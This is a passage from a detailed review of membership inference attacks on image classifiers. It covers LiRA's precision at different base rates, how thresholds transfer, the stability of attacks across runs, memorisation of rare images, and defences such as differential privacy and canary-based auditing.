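| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 98.5% | 8.9 | 55.7% | 0.15% | 54.6% | 0.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 10.4 | 58.4% | 0.13% | 53.0% | 0.08% |
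| CIFAR-100, ViT-4 | 59.8% | 22.0 | 62.4% | 0.14% | 83.8% | 1.42% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.9% | 34.2 | 67.5% | 0.18% | 65.3% | 3.38% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 88.4% | 27.5 | 63.7% | 0.23% | 59.1% | 0.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 96.9% | 37.1 | 71.8% | 0.15% | 67.8% | 0.28% |

LeakBoost made the biggest difference on AlexNet and ViT-4 (a small vision transformer), the two networks that fit their training images least closely, so overfitting doesn't explain where it succeeds. On CIFAR-10, ViT-4 had the smallest accuracy gap of the four networks and misclassified more than a quarter of its training images, yet LeakBoost raised the AUC from 53% to 81%. It found 239 of 10,000 members with only 10 false positives, far more than chance would produce.

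If other researchers confirm this result, it would mean that some networks with little overfitting leak much more through their weights than through their outputs. But LeakBoost's attacker is supposed to have no access to individual training images, and the experiments used 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members of each target to choose the attack's best settings from 72 combinations. The study also didn't run LiRA on the same networks, so it doesn't show how much access to the weights adds to a strong black-box attack.

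For ResNet-18, access to the weights seems to be a poor substitute for shadow models. LeakBoost's TPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.08%, and the study's four other white-box attacks reached at most 0.13%. LiRA used only the classifiers' probabilities and 255 shadow models, and it reached 10.27% on the standard ResNet-18 classifiers of Jebreel and Sánchez, even though these had a smaller accuracy gap.

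## How far can a positive finding about one image be trusted?

An attacker who concludes that a person's scan was in a training set needs to know how likely that conclusion is to be right. An ROC curve doesn't give this probability, which also depends on the share of tested images that are members. In a real attack, most of the images may be non-members, and the attacker has to choose a threshold without knowing which images are members.

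### Base rates and precision

The base rate, written π, is the share of members among the images the attacker might test. Precision, the share of "member" verdicts that are right, depends on it:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

LiRA had a TPR of 10.27% at an FPR of 0.098% against the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues. The table shows the results an attacker would get from testing 100,000 images at the threshold that gives these rates.

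| Base rate | Members tested | Members labelled "member" | Non-members labelled "member" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5,135 | 49 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,027 | 88 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 103 | 97 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 98 | 9% |

Every row uses the same point on the ROC curve. In the membership game, where a fair coin decides whether the image is a member, a "member" verdict is almost certainly right. If only one image in a hundred is a member, the same verdict is right slightly more than half the time.

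A "member" verdict multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR. On logarithmic axes, this factor is the curve's height above the line for guessing. Here it is 105, so with a base rate of 1% the odds rise from 1:99 to about 105:99. A precision of 95% means odds of 19:1, which requires a factor of 171 at a base rate of 10% and 1,881 at a base rate of 1%. At an FPR of 0.1% the factor can't exceed 1,000, so even an attack that found every member couldn't reach 95% precision at a base rate of 1%.

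The same correction applies to LiRA's likelihood ratio for a single image. The easy outlier described earlier had a ratio of 44, which gives it a 98% chance of being a member at a base rate of 50%, but only a 31% chance at a base rate of 1%.

The right base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues use 10% or less, because a training set is usually a small part of the population it comes from. Someone who tests random members of the public against a hospital's disease classifier would face a base rate far below 1%. An attacker who already knows that a person was treated for that disease at that hospital might start near 50%, but would have much less to learn. Rezaei and Liu argued in 2020 that high false-positive rates make attacks impractical when most candidates are non-members. LiRA, which came later, greatly reduced this problem but didn't remove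 it.

### Choosing a threshold without the answers

Researchers usually set thresholds with the target model's own membership list, which an outside attacker doesn't have. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic method. They treated each of their 256 models as the target in turn, found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on each of the other 255, and applied the median of those thresholds to the target.

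Their main results are for an intended FPR of 0.001%. When they set the threshold using the target's own membership list, LiRA made no false positives among about 25,000 non-members, so its measured precision was 100% at any base rate. The table shows the results for thresholds set using the shadow models.

| CIFAR-10 classifiers | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 10% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate |
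|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Pretrained | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Overfitting therefore makes "member" verdicts far more common and more reliable. An attacker can usually believe a positive result on an overfitted classifier, but has less reason to trust one on a well-trained classifier. Precision at a 10% base rate followed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, at 99.5%, 93.7% and 89.5% for the three versions, but was only 32.5% for the pretrained traffic-sign classifiers.

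These averages combine very different results. One false positive among 25,000 non-members is an FPR of 0.004%. At a base rate of 1%, it lowers the measured precision from 100% to about 91% for the standard version and to about 36% for the stronger version, where the attack correctly identifies far fewer members. The standard deviations in the last column are therefore large, at 6 percentage points for the standard version, 35 for the stronger one and 45 for the pretrained one.

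The stronger version's average FPR seems to come mostly from one of the 256 target models. The standard deviation across targets is 0.466 percentage points, 14 times the average. One target with an FPR of about 7.5% would produce almost exactly these figures if the others stayed close to the intended rate. On that target, the attack would have mislabelled nearly 1,900 non-members as members, and an attacker interested in only one image could not have noticed this.

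Part of the problem is that LiRA estimates separate standard deviations for each image. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used the same two standard deviations for all images, the FPR stayed at about 0.002% on all three versions. Precision at a 10% base rate rose to 96.7% for the stronger version and 83.5% for the pretrained one. In both cases, an attacker using this variant would find at least as many members and make fewer mistakes.

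A looser threshold is easier to transfer from one model to another. With an intended FPR of 0.1%, the actual rate on the standard classifiers was 0.101% and varied little between targets. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* reports similar success at an intended FPR of 1%, using thresholds averaged over ten simulated targets. But looser thresholds wrongly flag more non-members as members. With thresholds set for an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's precision at a 10% base rate was 92% on the standard version, 73% on the stronger one and 37% on the pretrained one. At an FPR of 1%, even an attack that found every member would have a precision of only 92% at that base rate.

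Another approach is to limit the share of "member" verdicts that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) compares each image's score with the scores of known non-members to estimate how likely a non-member would be to score that high. It then adjusts these probabilities so that the expected share of mistakes among all "member" verdicts stays below a chosen limit. The limit applies to the list of verdicts as a whole, not to each one. It also depends on the known non-members resembling the non-members under test.

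### Proving membership to someone else

Suitable non-members can be hard to find. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider someone who wants to convince a judge that a company used their work to train a model. The person could measure the attack's FPR on material that appeared after the company finished training, which can't have been in the training set. But newer material differs from older material, and the attack may be responding to that difference.

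Zhang and colleagues argue that the relevant FPR is the chance of a false accusation about this particular image, over all the models the company might have trained without it. Testing other non-members on one model gives a different number, even if they come from the right source. Suppose a certain photograph has a loss of 0 on half of the models trained without it and a loss of 1 on the rest, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. A rule that labels an image a member when its loss is below 0.5 makes no mistakes on the other non-members, so its FPR appears to be zero, but its FPR for this photograph is 50%.

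An outsider would have to retrain the model many times without the image to measure the relevant FPR. Zhang and colleagues consider this impossible for a large commercial model whose training set and methods are secret, and conclude that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence in such a case. They are mainly concerned with large generative models. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate how an image scores when it is left out of training, and training them for a small image classifier takes little compute. But the attacker still has to guess what else was in the training set.

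People can get a sound test if they prepare before publishing an image. Zhang and colleagues suggest publishing a version chosen at random from many alternatives. A photographer could make 1,000 copies of a picture with different faint marks, publish one of them, and later rank all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the published copy had no influence on the model, it would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. The random choice guarantees this without any retraining. This test can't help a patient whose scan is already in a hospital's files.

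Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label a non-member as a member if it closely resembles an image in the training set. They imagine an auditor who tells a court that a company used sensitive data unlawfully. The company could reply by showing how often the auditor's attack is wrong about images similar to those in question. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar images that the network has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training set.

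The harm from a false positive on an image that resembles a training image depends on whose image it is. If it is another scan of a patient in the training set, the attacker is wrong about the image but right that the patient's data was used. If it belongs to somebody else with a similar tumour, the attacker wrongly concludes that this person's data was used. An FPR measured on randomly chosen non-members will understate the risk of these errors, because few of those images closely resemble a member.

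### Do repeated attacks agree?

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also examined whether LiRA identifies the same training images each time. They repeated the experiment 12 times on the CIFAR-10 classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting, changing only the random seeds. Each run trained 256 models and produced a list of the images that LiRA correctly identified as training images in at least one of the 128 models trained on them.

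They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images on every list divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 images have 50 in common, they contain 150 different images, so their similarity is 50/150, or 33%.

| Intended FPR | Images on all 12 lists | Images on at least one list | Similarity of all 12 lists | Average similarity of two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
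| 0.001% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% | 49.8% |
| 0.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% | 52.1% |

The similarity of all 12 lists is a very strict measure, because an image that LiRA finds in 11 of the 12 runs counts as a disagreement, just like an image it finds only once. Agreement between two runs is higher. At the lower FPR, a list had about 1,550 images on average, and about 950 of them (62%) were also on the list from another run.

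Many of the disagreements came from images that LiRA identified in just one model. When the researchers counted only images identified in at least two of the 128 models, the number on at least one list fell from 4,833 to 2,260. The number on all 12 lists fell only from 367 to 321.

The rankings of images varied less between runs than the lists did. For each image, the researchers took the median log likelihood ratio among models that trained on it and subtracted the median among models that didn't. When they ranked all 50,000 images by this difference, the average rank correlation between two runs was 83.5%. The top of the ranking was less stable. Two runs shared 330 of their top 500 images on average, and all 12 runs shared 134. About 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed within the top 3%.

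These results mean that a developer who ran LiRA once and gave extra protection to the images it identified would miss others that the next training run might expose. They don't show that LiRA is wrong about any one model. Retraining can change which images a network memorises, so an attack may correctly detect a person's image in one model's training data but miss it in the next model's. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues note that this instability doesn't mean a model already in use is free of risk.

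Repeating the attack on a fixed target tests the attack more directly. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with seven attacks, running each six times with different random seeds. For every attack except LOSS, which involves no randomness, the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of members found by two runs was below 40%. Most of the variation came from how the attacker shuffled and divided the data for the shadow models, and using more shadow models reduced it only slightly. The attacks agreed most on CIFAR-100, which the researchers attribute to greater overfitting.

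They measured this at an FPR of 10%, which is far too high to be confident about any one image. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite the result as if the FPR had been 0.1%. Different attacks also tended to find different members, and their results overlapped less at lower FPRs.

A positive finding is more trustworthy when repeated runs of the attack agree. When Wang and colleagues counted only images that every run of an attack labelled as members, the precision of LiRA and two other attacks rose above 95%. That figure assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. A precision of 95% at a 50% base rate falls to 68% at a base rate of 10% and 16% at 1%. Requiring every run to agree also misses most members. With each run limited to an FPR of 0.1%, fewer than 10 of 15,000 members were identified by every run in most attacks.

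Wang and colleagues recovered some of these losses by combining four attacks, including LiRA. Their ensemble labels an image a member if all six runs of any one attack label it a member. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 5.0% of members on CIFAR-10 and 28.0% on CIFAR-100, while the best single run of any attack found 1.0% and 4.2%. Requiring only a majority of the six runs gave 5.6% and 20.8%.

The comparison probably exaggerates what an ensemble adds to a strong attack. Wang and colleagues used only 20 shadow models for LiRA, and a single run found 0.5% of members on CIFAR-10. They also set each run's threshold using the true membership of the target's images, which an outside attacker couldn't do.

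### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (March 2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that existing attacks pose little threat outside the laboratory. They set five conditions that an attack would have to meet at the same time:

1. **Disclosure:** The training data cover a whole population, no two people who look alike to the attacker have different confidential values, and the attacker's assumed knowledge is plausible.
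2. **No overfitting:** The target's accuracy gap is at most 10 points.
3. **Competitive accuracy:** The target's test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
4. **Reliability:** The attack finds some members at an FPR near zero, with a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%.
5. **Cost:** The attack is affordable. Training two or more extra models counts as a high cost.

They applied the last four conditions to 13 well-known attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information met the limit on overfitting, and 12 of 50 met the accuracy condition. They established reliability for 16 of the 61. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. No combination met all four conditions, and two, both on handwritten digits, met three. The attack by Long and colleagues needed 50 extra models and identified one member, and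 the attack by Watson and colleagues was not reliable.

This is good evidence that researchers have mostly tested attacks on unrealistic classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail on realistic ones, since a combination of attack and dataset can fail the conditions because nobody ran the right experiment. For example, LiRA on CIFAR-10 met the conditions on overfitting and reliability but failed the one on accuracy, because Carlini and colleagues had trained a network with 90% test accuracy, when the best published figure is 99.5%.

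The newer experiments by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues partly fill this gap and show how much depends on the cut-offs. Their pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers met the conditions on overfitting and accuracy, and both versions of LiRA had too low a precision against them. Their stronger classifiers, trained from scratch, had an accuracy gap of 4.7 points, and LiRA with shared standard deviations reached a precision of 96.7% against them. The accuracy of these classifiers was 94.1%, just below the required 94.5%.

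The condition on how much computation an attack takes is also debatable. Jebreel and colleagues reason that an attack is disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target, and point out that European data protection law takes account of the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. For a very large model, needing that much computation would rule out most attackers. But the 256 CIFAR-10 models in the newer experiments took about 29 hours to train on a desktop computer with one graphics card. A determined individual could manage that, even though it is 256 times the computation used to train the target.

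Their most general argument, which they call the membership paradox, concerns the first condition. If a training set covers only part of a population, a record that seems to match a person might belong to somebody else, so the person can plausibly deny any conclusion about their confidential details. If the set covers everyone, membership isn't secret. They argue that the attacker learns nothing certain in either case.

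The argument is strongest for tables of common attributes such as age and postcode. It is weaker for images, since two people are unlikely to have the same scan. It also doesn't address training sets where membership itself is the secret, such as Jebreel and colleagues' example of an addiction programme. A reliable finding can reveal that someone was a patient even if the training set doesn't cover a whole population.

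They conclude that strong defences that reduce accuracy are often unjustified, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements. Several of the critical results, including the review and the tests of LiRA under realistic conditions, come from the same group at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia. Other groups have independently reached sceptical conclusions. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos, at the University of Cyprus, found that attacks on classifiers with little overfitting have limitations that make them less practical, though they measured success by average accuracy.

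### The case for taking a few findings seriously

Carlini and colleagues instead count an attack on a sensitive dataset as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people, however many others it misses. Rahmani and colleagues likewise treat high precision as a sign that privacy is compromised for a small part of the data, even when the attack finds few members. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, LiRA found 3.99% of members, with a precision of 94.7% even at a base rate of 1%. By this standard, that result would be a serious breach if the images were medical scans.

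Aerni and colleagues add that an audit should use the strongest available attack, adapt it to the model's defences and concentrate on the most exposed images. A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) supports this caution with a proof that, in some simple settings, a successful attack needs far more examples from the population than the developer used for training. Current attacks may not make full use of what an attacker could learn about the population, so a model that resists them could still be vulnerable to a better-informed attacker. The result also partly supports the sceptics, because an attacker without that much data would fail in those settings.

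Much of the disagreement comes from applying one standard to both a developer's audit and an outsider's accusation that a model was trained on an image. Florian Tramèr co-authored the LiRA paper, the paper by Aerni and colleagues on strict audits, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues against using attacks as proof. These positions are compatible because a developer knows the training set, can retrain the model without a given image, and can measure how often the attack is wrong. An outsider can do none of this reliably.

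A finding can also do harm without being proof. In the first table above, at a base rate of 1%, a "member" verdict raises the chance that a person was in the training set from 1% to 51%. The Catalan group accepts in both papers that such uncertain findings could give an attacker leads to investigate. An insurer or a blackmailer might act on such a lead, which could harm the person whether or not the verdict was right.

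## Which images stay exposed without overfitting, and what protects them?

Most images that stay exposed are rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a network can't learn to classify them correctly from other images. Ordinary measures against overfitting reduce the number of exposed images, but seldom to zero. Differential privacy limits the risk for every image, but a strong guarantee greatly reduces accuracy.

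### Why a network may need to memorise rare images

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier may have to memorise some training images to do well on new ones. Each class contains many smaller groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will contain only one example of many rare groups. If nothing else in the training set indicates that example's label, the network can label it correctly only by memorising it.

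Memorising a group's only training example can improve accuracy on new images, depending on how rare the group is. In a training set of n images, it helps noticeably if the group makes up about one in n of all images, but hardly at all if the group is far rarer. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a training method that memorises the useful examples has to memorise the useless ones too.

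Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training images and 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training images are then the only one from their group. Each of these images that the classifier mislabels adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guessed the labels of these images would get nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 17% × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best achievable error rate in this example is about 15%.

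The same argument applies to mislabelled images. Memorising the given label makes sense when the training set has nothing similar, because that label is the best available guess, but memorising a wrong label can do harm when many similar images are labelled correctly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

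### Measuring memorisation one image at a time

Feldman defines how much a training method memorises an image's label as the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = Pr(correct if trained on the image) − Pr(correct if trained on everything else)

A memorisation value of 1 means that the network always classifies the image correctly when it trained on that image and never does when it didn't. The probability of a correct classification with the image in the training set is the correctness attack's TPR on that image, and the probability without it is the attack's FPR. Memorisation is the difference between the two, so it equals the attack's advantage on the image.

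Averaged over the training set, memorisation is expected to equal the accuracy gap. An accuracy gap of 6 points could mean that the network slightly memorised every image, or that it completely memorised 6% of them and none of the rest. A few people may therefore be fully exposed even when the gap is small.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) scored how strongly networks memorised each image. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared those that trained on a given image with those that didn't. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain a network without each of 50,000 images in turn. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

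To test whether memorisation helps, they looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, where memorising the training image made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the test image correctly. They found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Of these test images, 774 depended on just one training image, as Feldman's theory predicts.

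Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people collected the images. Nearly all the pairs with the strongest effects were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were just similar pictures. The benefit was also modest on ImageNet, where removing every image with a score of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

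### Adding unusual images on purpose

Carlini and colleagues tested whether unusual images are easier to attack by adding 1,000 of them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained shadow models on the enlarged set and measured how far apart each added image's "in" and "out" scores were:

d = |in mean − out mean| / (in standard deviation + out standard deviation)

If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold d standard deviations above the "out" mean is also d standard deviations below the "in" mean. When d is 1, an attacker using that threshold has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16% on the image. When d is 3, the rates are 99.9% and 0.1%. In the earlier LiRA example, d is 0.25 for the easy inlier, 1.6 for the easy outlier and 2 for the hard outlier.

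Ordinary CIFAR-10 images had values close to zero. The added images, from least to most exposed, were:

1. ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, with correct labels
2. CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels
3. CIFAR-10 test pictures with wrong labels

The last two groups both had meaningless labels, but the pictures of objects from the network's ten classes were more exposed. A network that hasn't trained on a frog labelled "truck" is probably sure the picture shows a frog, so its confidence in "truck" is almost zero. It is less sure about an object outside the ten classes, so training on that picture changes its confidence in the assigned label less.

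The most exposed images in the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set are mislabelled or unusual. Aerni and colleagues show a bird on a car, a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings, and people labelled as a truck.

### Attacks on classifiers with small accuracy gaps

Attackers can find such images even when a classifier hardly overfits. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked networks that were trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and had an accuracy gap of less than one point. Their attack tests only images unlike any others. It compares the target's loss on each image with the losses expected for non-members, and here it answered "member" if the target's loss was lower than 99% of them.

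Long and colleagues found only 16 of 20,000 images unusual enough to attack. They tested each one on 100 target models, half of which had trained on it. The attack correctly labelled the image a member in 591 of 800 cases (74%) and wrongly did so in 42 of the other 800, a precision of 93%. Its FPR was therefore 5.3%, although the threshold should have kept it to about 1%. With a much stricter threshold, the attack still found 24% of members and had no false positives.

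Sixteen images are 0.08% of the total, so finding 74% of them adds only 0.06 percentage points to the TPR over all members. A developer who checked the pooled ROC curve at an FPR of 0.1% would probably not notice that these images are exposed.

Khalil and colleagues looked for exposed images in their best CIFAR-10 classifier, a DenseNet with 91.78% test accuracy and an accuracy gap of 8 points. Simple attacks still had an AUC of 56% and an advantage of 15 points. They selected the members that a loss-based attack identified at an FPR of 1% and mapped how the network represents each class. Most of the selected images lay at the edges of their classes. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision often highlighted irrelevant details, such as a red net in front of a cat or people riding on a truck.

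This is weaker evidence than the insertion experiment because the attack used a shared loss threshold, so some of the selected images may have been easy to classify rather than exposed.

### Regularisation, dropout and label smoothing

Khalil and colleagues also compared several defences on the same network. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, much like weight decay.

| Defence | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Attack advantage (points) |
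|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 87.91% | 60.27% | 22.07 |
| Moderate L2 | 99.99% | 91.46% | 57.11% | 19.13 |
| Moderate L2 + 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 56.00% | 15.44 |
| Moderate L2 + 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 53.61% | 7.52 |
| Ten times the L2 | 60.35% | 59.71% | 50.06% | 0.82 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 67.33% | 37.04 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.95 | 59.51% | 59.55% | 50.00% | 0.53 |

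Moderate L2 regularisation with 25% dropout raised test accuracy by almost 4 points and cut the attack's advantage by about a third. Stronger protection reduced accuracy. The heaviest L2 setting and differential privacy gave almost the same accuracy and the same near-zero advantage. Training with differential privacy took twice as long, but it provides a privacy guarantee that L2 doesn't.

Label smoothing made attacks much more successful, although the accuracy gap grew by only 1.5 points. One likely reason is that smoothing trains the network to give every member nearly the same confidence. Members' scores then cluster more tightly around that target than non-members' scores do.

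These results come from two simple attacks, one based on loss and one on entropy, and from average measures of success. Khalil and colleagues left measuring TPRs at low FPRs to future work. Even if a simple attack has an AUC of 56%, LiRA could therefore identify a few images almost every time.

### The limit that differential privacy puts on the ROC curve

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each update, it clips, or shrinks, any image's gradient that exceeds a set size, then adds random noise to the batch's total. Clipping limits how much one image can move the weights, and the noise hides the influence that image still has.

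The formal definition compares training with and without one image. For any set S of possible models:

Pr(model is in S, trained with the image) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model is in S, trained without it) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding it, often 0.00001. The limit on an attack follows in three steps:

1. Choose an attack and an image, and let S be all the models for which the attack answers "member".
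2. The first probability is then the attack's TPR on this image, and the second is its FPR.
3. Substituting them gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

This limit holds for every image and every training set, so it also holds for averages over images, such as a pooled ROC curve. The same argument applied to "non-member" answers gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters at higher FPRs. The table shows the highest TPR that both limits allow, ignoring δ.

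| ε | At 0.001% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4.95 | 0.14% | 14% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

On logarithmic axes, the first limit is a straight line parallel to the line for guessing. If each tenfold step takes up 2 centimetres, the limit is 9 millimetres above the guessing line for an ε of 1 and 43 millimetres above it for an ε of 4.95. Where the FPR is extremely small, the limit levels off at a TPR of δ. The second limit flattens the line just below a TPR of 100%.

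A differential privacy guarantee can be weak on average and still restrict the left end of the ROC curve. Its two limits together allow an advantage of up to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 46 percentage points when ε is 1. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same guarantee keeps the TPR below 0.3%, which is three times the TPR of guessing.

Measured protection can be much better than the guarantee. An ε of 4.95 allows an advantage of nearly 99 points, but Khalil and colleagues measured about half a point. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably, and that adding very little noise made it no better than guessing, even though the provable ε was very large. The gap exists partly because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible image and training set, which real data may never resemble. A stronger attack might also have found more.

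### How much accuracy differential privacy costs

Training with an ε of 4.95 need not reduce accuracy as much as it did in Khalil and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists the best DP-SGD results for a Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 81.4% at the loosest privacy setting and 56.4% at an ε of 1, which is close to Khalil and colleagues' 60% despite a much stronger guarantee. The paper's own method reached 82.96% at an ε of 1, but that guarantee isn't equivalent to DP-SGD's because it covers only the images and not their labels.

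Private training lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet at an ε of 8, a setting that allows almost any TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Starting from a pretrained network makes the loss of accuracy much smaller. In the same paper, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then privately fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 92% to 94% at an ε of 8, compared with 97.2% without privacy. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images, because the pretraining wasn't private.

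A hospital might not get similar results. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that progress on CIFAR-10 did not transfer to medical images, and that several successful techniques didn't work on every dataset or network. The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. Feldman and Zhang point out that limiting memorisation does most harm to under-represented groups, because the network has few other examples of them to learn from. In a medical dataset, these could be the patients with the rarest forms of a disease, who are also likely to be among the most exposed.

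### Why removing the exposed images may expose others

If only a few images are exposed, a developer could try deleting them and retraining, which Khalil and colleagues suggest as one possible defence. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models to measure how exposed each image was, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and repeated the attack on models trained on the other 45,000.

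At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA originally found 1.5% of members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that remained after the removal. If the removal had not affected those images, the new TPR would also have been 0.1%. Instead, it was 0.6%, so removing the exposed images had exposed others.

They ruled out several other explanations:

- **Chance:** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
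- **A smaller training set:** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the ROC curve almost unchanged.
- **Spare capacity:** Removing the outliers might have left the network with room to memorise other images. But filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures didn't protect the remaining images.

The effect seems to come from small groups of similar images. For ten images that became much more exposed, the attack's advantage rose from 42 to 80 points after the removal. Deleting just the 25 most influential training images for each one produced more than half of that rise. This fits Feldman's theory, since an image that resembles only a few unusual training images becomes the only one of its kind without them.

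If the people most at risk ask a company to remove their data from a model, others may become easier to identify. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues also describe how an attacker could request the deletion of images that protect a particular person. Adding copies of an exposed image doesn't protect it either, because an attacker then has to distinguish between two copies and none, which is easier than distinguishing between one and none.

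### Testing defences on the most exposed images

A defence can lower the average TPR yet leave the most exposed people unprotected. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences on canaries, which are images added to the training set to imitate its most exposed members. The developer trains multiple models, includes each canary in the training set of a random half of them, and measures the TPR and FPR on the canaries alone.

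The choice of canaries matters because random CIFAR-10 images would only reproduce the low average TPR for the whole dataset. With the 500 most exposed images as canaries, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 63%, well below the 99.9% for the single most exposed image. Using 500 randomly mislabelled images came close to that worst case. The canaries also need to differ from one another. If they all showed boats on land, the network would learn to recognise boats on land, and each image would be less exposed.

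Aerni and colleagues used this method to test five defences that offer no formal guarantee, including:

- **RelaxLoss,** which reverses the direction of training whenever a batch's average loss falls below a target
- **SELENA,** which trains several networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network to imitate their outputs on images they didn't train on
- **HAMP,** which discourages overconfidence during training and replaces the model's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order

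All five defences had at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the researchers adapted LiRA to each defence and measured its success on suitable canaries, they found about ten times as much leakage as the standard tests had shown. A better average isn't enough to protect every image. RelaxLoss, for example, stops the average training loss from getting too low, which should reduce the loss ratio, but a batch can meet the target average loss even if the network memorises one image in it.

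DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy, protected the canaries better than any of the five defences did at a similar accuracy. It used so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. Aerni and colleagues note that reaching more than 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 currently requires an ε above 100 million. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy, which made the defences look better than they were.

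Adapting the attack matters most for defences that only alter the outputs. Khalil and colleagues propose blending each image's raw scores with those of a typical image from its predicted class. On their best classifier, this cut the measured advantage from 15.4 to 7.7 points without changing its accuracy. But the correctness attack, which ignores the probabilities, would still have an advantage of 8.1 points.

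The canaries must also suit the defence. In self-supervised learning, most of the network trains on images without labels, so a wrong label barely affects what it memorises, and mislabelled canaries would make the defence look safer than it is. Aerni and colleagues say that how to find the most exposed kind of image for a new defence is still an open problem.
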